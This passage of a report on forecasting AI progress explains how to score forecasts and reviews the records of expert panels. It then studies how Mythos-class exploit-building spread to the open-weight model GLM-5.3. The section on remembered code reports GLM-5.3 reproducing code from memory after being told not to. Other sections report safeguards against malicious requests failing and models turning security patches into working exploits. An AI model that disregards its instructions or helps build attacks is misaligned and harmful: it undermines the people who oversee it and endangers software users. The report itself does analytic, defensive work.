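3. Move the cut-off three months forward and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors, separately for each distance ahead, and compare them with the errors of a simple baseline.

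A backtest has to exclude later corrections as well as later models. METR lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% in March 2026, so a backtest with a January 2026 cut-off has to use the uncorrected figures. One-year forecasts from neighbouring cut-offs overlap, so one unusual year can make several of them wrong. Quarterly cut-offs from January 2023 to January 2025 give nine such forecasts, but at most three of them cover separate years.

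Testing a forecasting method by hiding a random fifth of the data, as statisticians often do, makes the method look better than it is. Suppose the best score on a benchmark, measured every six months, goes 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 45%, 65%, because developers found a new way to train models after the fourth measurement. If the random split hides the 45%, a method can average the scores on either side, 25% and 65%, and get it exactly right. A forecaster who had only the first four scores would have extended the trend and predicted 30%, which is 15 points too low.

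Model families cause a similar problem. If the data include a family's small and medium models, the method can use them to predict the large one, and the error will be smaller than for a model from an unfamiliar company. The solution is to fit the method to all families but one, predict the omitted family, and repeat this for each family. The date cut-off still applies. A model distilled from another company's model belongs in its teacher's family.

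The usual baselines are that nothing will change and that the last trend will continue. For an availability lag, a baseline might be that the next capability will take as long to spread as the last one did. The comparison gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − (average error of the method / average error of the baseline).

A skill of 0 means the method was no better than the baseline. In the study that judged new models from their transcripts, the best method had an error of 0.26 and the baseline, a simple average, had an error of 1.37, which gives a skill of 0.81. A forecaster who tries ten methods and reports only the best one's skill will overstate it, because that method probably also benefited from luck. Choosing a method without using the last year of data, then testing only that method on that year, gives a fairer figure.

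### Scoring a probability

Suppose a government asks two forecasters whether an open-weight model will reach a certain level within six months. One gives it 30% and the other 70%, and a model does reach it. The two most common scoring rules are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic loss = −ln(probability given to what happened),

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better in both.

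| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | −ln 0.30 = 1.20 |
| 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | −ln 0.70 = 0.36 |
| 50%, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on the individual questions. Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", as Brier originally did, which doubles every score.

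Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports p expects a Brier score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0.30. If the rule were the absolute difference between p and o, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and the best report would be 0%.

The Brier score and the logarithmic loss differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic loss is therefore more informative about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal. It is infinite for a forecaster who gave a 0% chance to something that happened.

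The 70% forecaster scored better in the example, but events given a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now favour the 70% forecaster by only 7 to 3. Even ten events may not show which forecaster is better. If the events are independent and each has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who always says 70% will still outscore one who always says 30% in about 5% of such sets of ten, and tie in another 10%.

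Forecasters in real contests usually have much closer scores. In a Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That margin was so small compared with the variation between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least as much about 94% of the time.

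### Scoring dates and ranges

A forecast about when something will happen can be scored before it happens. The invented forecast at the beginning of this report put the probability that an open-weight model would repair at least half of a set of security flaws at 30% by the middle of 2027, 60% by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028. Suppose a second forecaster expected slower progress and gave 10%, 25% and 50% for the same dates. If no model has done this by the end of 2027, both forecasters can be scored on the probability they gave to that outcome, which was 40% for the first and 75% for the second.

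| What has happened | Loss of the faster forecaster | Loss of the slower forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of 2027 | −ln 0.40 = 0.92 | −ln 0.75 = 0.29 |
| A model passes during 2028 | −ln 0.25 = 1.39 | −ln 0.25 = 1.39 |
| Nothing by the end of 2028 | −ln 0.15 = 1.90 | −ln 0.50 = 0.69 |

The forecaster who expected slower progress is ahead at the end of 2027, but if a model passes during 2028, their final losses will be equal because both gave that year a 25% probability. Each loss in the table replaces the earlier one.

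Leaving out questions about events that have not yet happened would distort the ranking, because a forecaster who answered "within a year" to every question would score very well.

Many forecasts are ranges, such as a 90% interval for next year's best score. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Of twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain the outcome. If only fifteen do, the forecaster was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get fifteen or fewer only about 4% of the time.

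A forecaster can get perfect coverage with intervals so wide that they are useless. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. If the outcome is 55%, an interval from 40% to 60% scores 20 and one from 10% to 90% scores 80. If the outcome is 65%, the narrow interval scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 and the wide one still scores 80.

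### How panels of experts have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for a forecasting tournament about risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that both groups assigned to what AI later achieved. The logarithmic losses below are calculated from those probabilities.

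| Achievement | Superforecasters | Loss | Domain experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
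| Average | 9.7% | 2.60 | 24.6% | 1.55 |

A benchmark score can fall in many ranges, so giving the right range a low probability is a less serious error than it would be on a yes-or-no question. Still, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

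Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

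Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a date, and researchers can score their answers fully only because the gold medal came early. Cautious forecasters may do better on milestones that AI has not yet reached, so the early results alone can overstate how much they underestimated the pace of progress.

More recent panels have also underestimated test scores. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on one quarterly set of problems.

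This set has only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the article. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the best result from many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. The forecast was too low for the question asked, but the result is only weak evidence that models were already at the level experts expected for 2030.

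In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

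The public's median was therefore already too low, and the other two would be right only if the record rose by less than half an hour in more than seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours, doubling every 207 days (the long-run pace) gives 3.5 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every 89 days (the more recent pace) gives almost 11. METR estimated both rates for horizons at 50% success. The panel's forecasts match the slower trend and may have come from it.

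The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team within months of the survey. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team.

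Forecasting panels made the opposite mistake about what novices would do with a model. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many participants would complete the core sequence of tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
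|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected models to help considerably. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard it is for beginners. But only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts will be worth scoring because forecasters who have just been surprised may overcorrect.

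People who hear that they have underestimated AI's test scores might raise all their forecasts, and so make their forecasts about novices worse.

In another survey, people closer to the field predicted benchmark results more accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 respondents, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, made predictions for the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

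| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

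The largest error in forecasting benchmark scores was on Cybench, partly because many respondents wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting a published score also requires predicting whether developers will publish it.

The respondents did less well on OpenAI's own risk ratings. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The three questions are related and concern one company, so the score is weak evidence about the respondents' skill.

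### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, erred in the other direction. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered roughly six months of the scenario.

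The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The group averaged within each category before combining the categories, so that computing wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group's choice is sensible because it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. It would have been more convincing if the group had chosen the weights before seeing the results.

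In one case, it was unclear which prediction to score. The group had published a graph of future time horizons that contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind it. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the forecast was too fast, depending on whether they used the graph or the model.

A wrong starting estimate can also distort a forecast's grade. The group had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. It later estimated that the speed-up at the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning, so progress on that measure looked nearly a year behind the scenario, even though AI had improved. The AI Futures Project has argued that this made the grading unfairly harsh, but the overestimate was still an error, because anyone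 planning around the scenario would have relied on it.

Members of the group showed the same tendency in the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them did worst, relative to other forecasters, on benchmarks where they had overestimated progress. The group's estimates of when AI would automate coding moved later during 2025. By August 2026 its timelines had shortened slightly again, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

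### How the test of a forecast can fail

A benchmark can change between the forecast and the outcome. SWE-bench Verified had many faulty problems, and OpenAI stopped using it. Epoch AI corrected the final OSWorld score in the AI Digest survey from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the correction doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench outcome was based on only five of the benchmark's seven problems. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* annulled its question on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so forecasters got no score for it.

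Forecasters can guard against changes to a benchmark by naming its version and keeping a copy of its problems, scaffold and grading code. If the maintainers repair the benchmark, testers can run a few models on both versions to estimate how much the repair changes the scores. Annulling the question should be a last resort, because organisations tend to retire benchmarks that models have nearly solved, so annulled questions will often be ones where the boldest forecasters were right. Scoring the forecast up to the retirement date, as with any event that has not happened by the time observation ends, keeps that evidence.

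Sometimes a company changes the threshold that a forecast depends on. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the forecast could not be scored. The question should have quoted the threshold's definition in full and named an outside judge to apply it if OpenAI changed its framework.

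A forecasting question that names a judge also needs to define its terms. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Bostrom decides the answer, but he may change his mind about what the term means. It is safer for the judge to apply a written definition without knowing who made which forecast.

Many results from one model family can make a small amount of evidence look large. Suppose a method predicts the scores of ten versions of the same model, and its errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. The ten results carry as much information about its average error as

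10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent results. An evaluator can give each family the same total weight, however many versions it has. To calculate the uncertainty, the evaluator should resample whole families at random, because resampling individual models would treat the ten as separate tests.

People also tend to publicise the forecasts that came true. If 16 people answer four yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all four right, and that person's record may be the only one publicised. Registering every forecast in advance and publishing the whole record guards against this. State of AI Report does this for its yearly predictions. It has graded 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Including the misses makes the record credible, but without probabilities nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good.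 The expected hit rate ranges from almost 100% for near-certain events to less than half for surprising ones.

*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for the 2024 essay of that name, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. The prediction it rates as wrong, that open-source models would fade, concerned diffusion. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to reinterpret an awkward result later.

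Warnings are also hard to score, because a good one may prevent what it predicts. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down hospitals within a year. The government responds by making hospitals repair their systems, and no attack succeeds. The analyst's Brier score is 0.36, although the warning may have been accurate and useful. If nobody corrects for this, the analysts whose warnings have the most effect will get the worst scores.

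One remedy is to forecast the capability separately from the harm. A laboratory can check whether a free model can complete a given attack on a test network, whatever hospitals do. Another remedy is to give a separate probability of harm for each way governments and companies might respond. In the institute's biology study, experts considered a scenario in which AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 1.25% in that scenario, and 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Only the estimate that matches what governments and companies do can later be scored.

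Very small probabilities are hard to check. If a year passes without an epidemic, a forecaster who said 0.3% gets a logarithmic loss of 0.003 and one who said 1.5% gets 0.015. The record would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic. Attempts that defences stop, such as blocked orders or failed intrusions, are more frequent than disasters, so forecasts of them can be scored much sooner, though better detection also raises those counts.

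Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about how well a defence works. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask for a conditional forecast usually want to know about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to require screening when they already see signs of danger, so the risk could be higher in years with screening than in years without it, even if screening helps. Introducing a defence in different places at different times, in an order chosen by lottery, would separate its effect from the effect of the danger that prompted it. The government could secure the hospitals in such an order and compare successful intrusions at the secured hospitals and at those still waiting.

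## A test case in computer security, April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit turns a software flaw into a working attack. According to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5 em teste* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to 12 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

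Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which also builds exploits on its own. By the autumn, people could therefore compare their April predictions with events. Some had predicted when models outside Anthropic's control would do what Mythos Preview did (availability), and others had predicted damage.

### The forecasts of April

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), from Lambert's newsletter on AI models, collects several of the April statements. The table adds a forecast from *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) and one that Exame attributes to Anthropic.

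| Date | Who | Forecast | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" | Availability |
| 7 April | Anthropic | The fallout "could be severe" | Damage |
| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger | Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and "It would be chaos" | Damage |
| 10 April | Rob Wiblin, a podcast host | "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model | Damage |
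| 28 April | Chmura | Attackers will probably exploit more known but unrepaired flaws over the next months | Damage |
| No date given | Anthropic, according to Exame | Other companies will develop Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months | Availability |

Anthropic's statement of 7 April has no deadline or test, so almost any strong release could confirm it. The version in Exame gives a range of dates, but only in paraphrase, and the result depends on which companies count. If OpenAI counts, 6 months was far too long an estimate, because its GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. AISI tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in six runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed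 an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three runs out of ten, which no model had done before.

If the forecast was about models that anyone can download, its range runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027. GLM-5.3 came out before that range began, so the forecast dates were too late if GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-class. Otherwise, the forecast was still unresolved at the end of October.

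Wiblin and Mowshowitz predicted what would happen if attackers had Mythos Preview when defenders had barely begun to use it. Anthropic kept access to the model restricted, so later events can't be used to test those forecasts directly. Chmura's forecast doesn't depend on that condition, but a rise in attacks over a few months could have many causes.

### Waiting for an open model

A forecaster could have predicted a date by adding a past availability lag to 7 April. The estimates of that lag circulating at the time, and those AISI published in July, give very different dates.

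| Lag | Predicted match with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Epoch AI's average on its general index since 2023) | Late July 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI on hacking, July 2026) | August to November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI on hacking, models from most of 2025) | October 2026 to February 2027 |

As AISI had cautioned, the lag it reported didn't predict whether open-weight models would match April's jump. If Anthropic and OpenAI had found something hard to copy, the wait could have been much longer than any earlier lag.

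Moonshot released Kimi K3, the next open-weight model, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs, compared with six for Mythos Preview. This suggests that the average lag from Epoch AI's general index would have been too short an estimate for this skill.

Z.ai was already closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released on 16 June, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in computer security, a lag of four months.

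On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments. The training included practice at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai made this advance in two months, and a forecaster who looked only at GLM-5.2's size, or at how much computing Z.ai could afford for a larger model, would have had little reason to expect it.

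Only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 at first. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, so the lag behind Mythos Preview's announcement is 4.2 months for the partners and 4.7 months for anyone with a suitable server. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters. At the 0.54 bytes per parameter that Epoch AI assumed for compressed models, the weights alone take up about 160 GiB, more than five times the memory of a top gaming card. Home users had to wait until September for a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and whether they can run it depends on their hardware.

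Z.ai had promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users and to train the model to reject malicious requests. These safeguards failed in outside tests.

### Does GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The main numbers behind this are in Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. That is 12.2% against 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

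√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The 95% interval would run from a lead of about 3 points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 points for Mythos Preview. The test therefore found no clear difference between the models, but it did not show that they are equal. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed about one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

The attempts were not independent either, because the models tried each of the benchmark's 41 vulnerabilities about ten times. Two hypothetical cases, both with exactly 50 and 56 successes, show how much this matters.

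| Invented case | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 always exploits the same five flaws. Mythos Preview always exploits those five, and a sixth in 6 of 10 attempts. | 1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 always exploits the same five flaws. Mythos Preview always exploits five different ones, and a further flaw in 6 of 10 attempts. | 7.9 points |

Each of these figures is the standard deviation of the 41 differences between the models' success rates, one for each flaw, divided by √41. In the second case, the models would have nearly the same score but no exploits in common, which few people would call parity. The totals can't show which case is closer to the truth, but the results for each flaw would.

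Anthropic also ran an internal test with 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks only about 1.7% of the time, so GLM-5.3 is very probably better at this than the other two, though this doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified when it announced them, make the gap look wider. CNA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's 12% and 14% because the benchmark can also measure partial progress towards a working attack, while Anthropic's figures count only complete exploits. Z.ai also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 could be about 24 points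 behind Mythos 5 and still nearly equal to Mythos Preview.

Another of Z.ai's tests suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos 5 at sustained work. In the first two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, so the gap widened. GLM-5.2 had similarly stalled partway through AISI's simulated network.

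Results were similar for longer operations. In Irregular's tests of simulated attacks with many dependent steps, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, but the difference is too large to dismiss. However, this compares GLM-5.3 with the frontier in September, not with Mythos Preview, which dates from April.

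### Remembered code

Some of GLM-5.3's successes may not reflect skill at finding vulnerabilities. Irregular gave it open-source programs and asked it to find vulnerabilities in them. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this. In another test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers, even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

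Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 may have memorized some of the vulnerable programs' code, perhaps including the repaired versions. This would be a form of data contamination and would affect what its score can predict. Mythos 5 may have memorized some of the code too, so the comparison between the two models could be less distorted than either score.

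Memorisation can't account for all of GLM-5.3's ability. Anthropic's researchers also used it to look for flaws nobody had reported. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers were skilled, chose the target and could recognise a promising result, so the exercise provides little evidence about what novices would find.

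### Four months or six

In an estimate published on 16 October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. CAISI's assessment of 17 September put it about four months behind the leading US systems. The two estimates may disagree less than they seem to, depending on the starting date used for each.

| Date from which the lag counts | CAISI: about 4 months | Barry: 6 to 7 months |
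|---|---|---|
| Announcement of GLM-5.3, 14 August | Mid-April | Mid-January to mid-February |
| Release of the weights, about 28 August | Late April | Late January to late February |
| Publication of the estimate | Mid-May | Mid-March to mid-April |

CAISI's figure is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, whichever date CAISI counts back from. Barry's figure is consistent with a match only if he counts back from the publication of his estimate. If he counts from either release date, GLM-5.3 ranks level on the index with the closed models of February, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and below Mythos Preview.

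Epoch AI did count lag back from each calendar day in its May study of open-weight models in general. But a model's lag is usually counted back from its own release, and by that measure the index contradicts the claim of parity. Anthropic's internal test supports the claim, since GLM-5.3 succeeded at tasks that Opus 4.6 never completed. An index averages several skills, so GLM-5.3 could well be close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but closer to the February models at everything else.

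The case for parity also comes mainly from a company with a stake in the result. Anthropic predicted that capabilities like Mythos Preview's would spread, ran the comparison, and announced that they had spread. It also competes with Z.ai for customers, and it gains if businesses come to see cheap open-weight models as dangerous. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In June, a US government decision to block foreign access to Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend that model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the opening this created for Chinese rivals.

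That is a reason to check its results rather than discard them. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn mentions Anthropic's financial motive but still agrees with its warning, having published a similar one earlier. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but it is a US government body assessing a Chinese product, so it isn't disinterested either. Z.ai benefits from high scores. The strongest evidence would come from an outside group testing both models on the same tasks, with the same budget and scaffold, and reporting the results for each flaw.

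### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

A few weeks before his 30 October article, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. He accepted that a leak would have caused more security incidents, but expected existing trends to accelerate, without a sudden change in risk. He thought the people warning about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of substantial new harm, and were likely to be wrong.

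The argument uses what happened after August to judge what would have happened after April, but defenders were in a different position by August. Participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the intervening months. If they repaired many of the most dangerous ones, a quiet September is partly the result of restricting Mythos Preview, and is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic hadn't restricted it. This is the problem of the successful warning again. However, the flaws still had to be repaired after they were found, and jyn considers getting the repairs onto people's machines the hard part. Without a count of the flaws removed from users' computers, nobody can say how much the head start helped.

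Lambert's inference also depends on GLM-5.3 being about as good as Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 scores well below it on Epoch AI's index, the lack of visible harm is weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview would have done. And a month is a short time for criminals to build a new model into their work.

In the second half of October, developers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service that stores and manages software projects. People began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that security incident responders were under strain. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

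In an article the next day, Lambert kept most of his earlier position but wrote that he was nervous about it. Some critics had told him that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. He answered by quoting Wiblin and Anthropic, and called Mowshowitz's warning of chaos more reasonable. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and that it may have been the wrong word. He now expects a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software. He thinks people will manage it, as they have managed other problems. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

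Neither side had set a threshold in advance, so both could cite October's events as support. A disclosure means that someone has found a flaw, and often that a repair is coming. One would expect thousands more disclosures if Glasswing were working, but also if attackers had found the flaws first. Lambert took the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Even the Binance theft is weak evidence, as Lambert noted, because cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

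### From a working exploit to a victim

Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security repair before users receive the update, and attackers can work out the flaw from the repair. Epoch AI tested whether AI models could carry out this specific attack. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A user who visited a website set up for the attack could lose files without doing anything else.

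This supports the mechanism behind Chmura's forecast, that AI would shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it. It also resembles an earlier result from Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs. The two figures don't show whether the systems are equally capable, because six releases is a count rather than a success rate. The exploits in Anthropic's test could also run code on the victim's computer, while Lambert's quotation from the Epoch AI study describes the theft of files.

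The cost can be far lower. In another of Anthropic's tests, the small model GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a criminal group. Delivering published fixes to users sooner would protect them whatever the model costs.

An attack takes more than an exploit. Lambert points out that the attacker in the Firefox case must also get people to visit the website before they update. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he thinks this underrates what open models change. He argues that no single task holds back most criminal groups, and that an agent they run privately could help them at many stages of an operation. If he is right, the damage would appear as more frequent and more ambitious attacks of familiar kinds, and nothing would show that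 a new model was involved.

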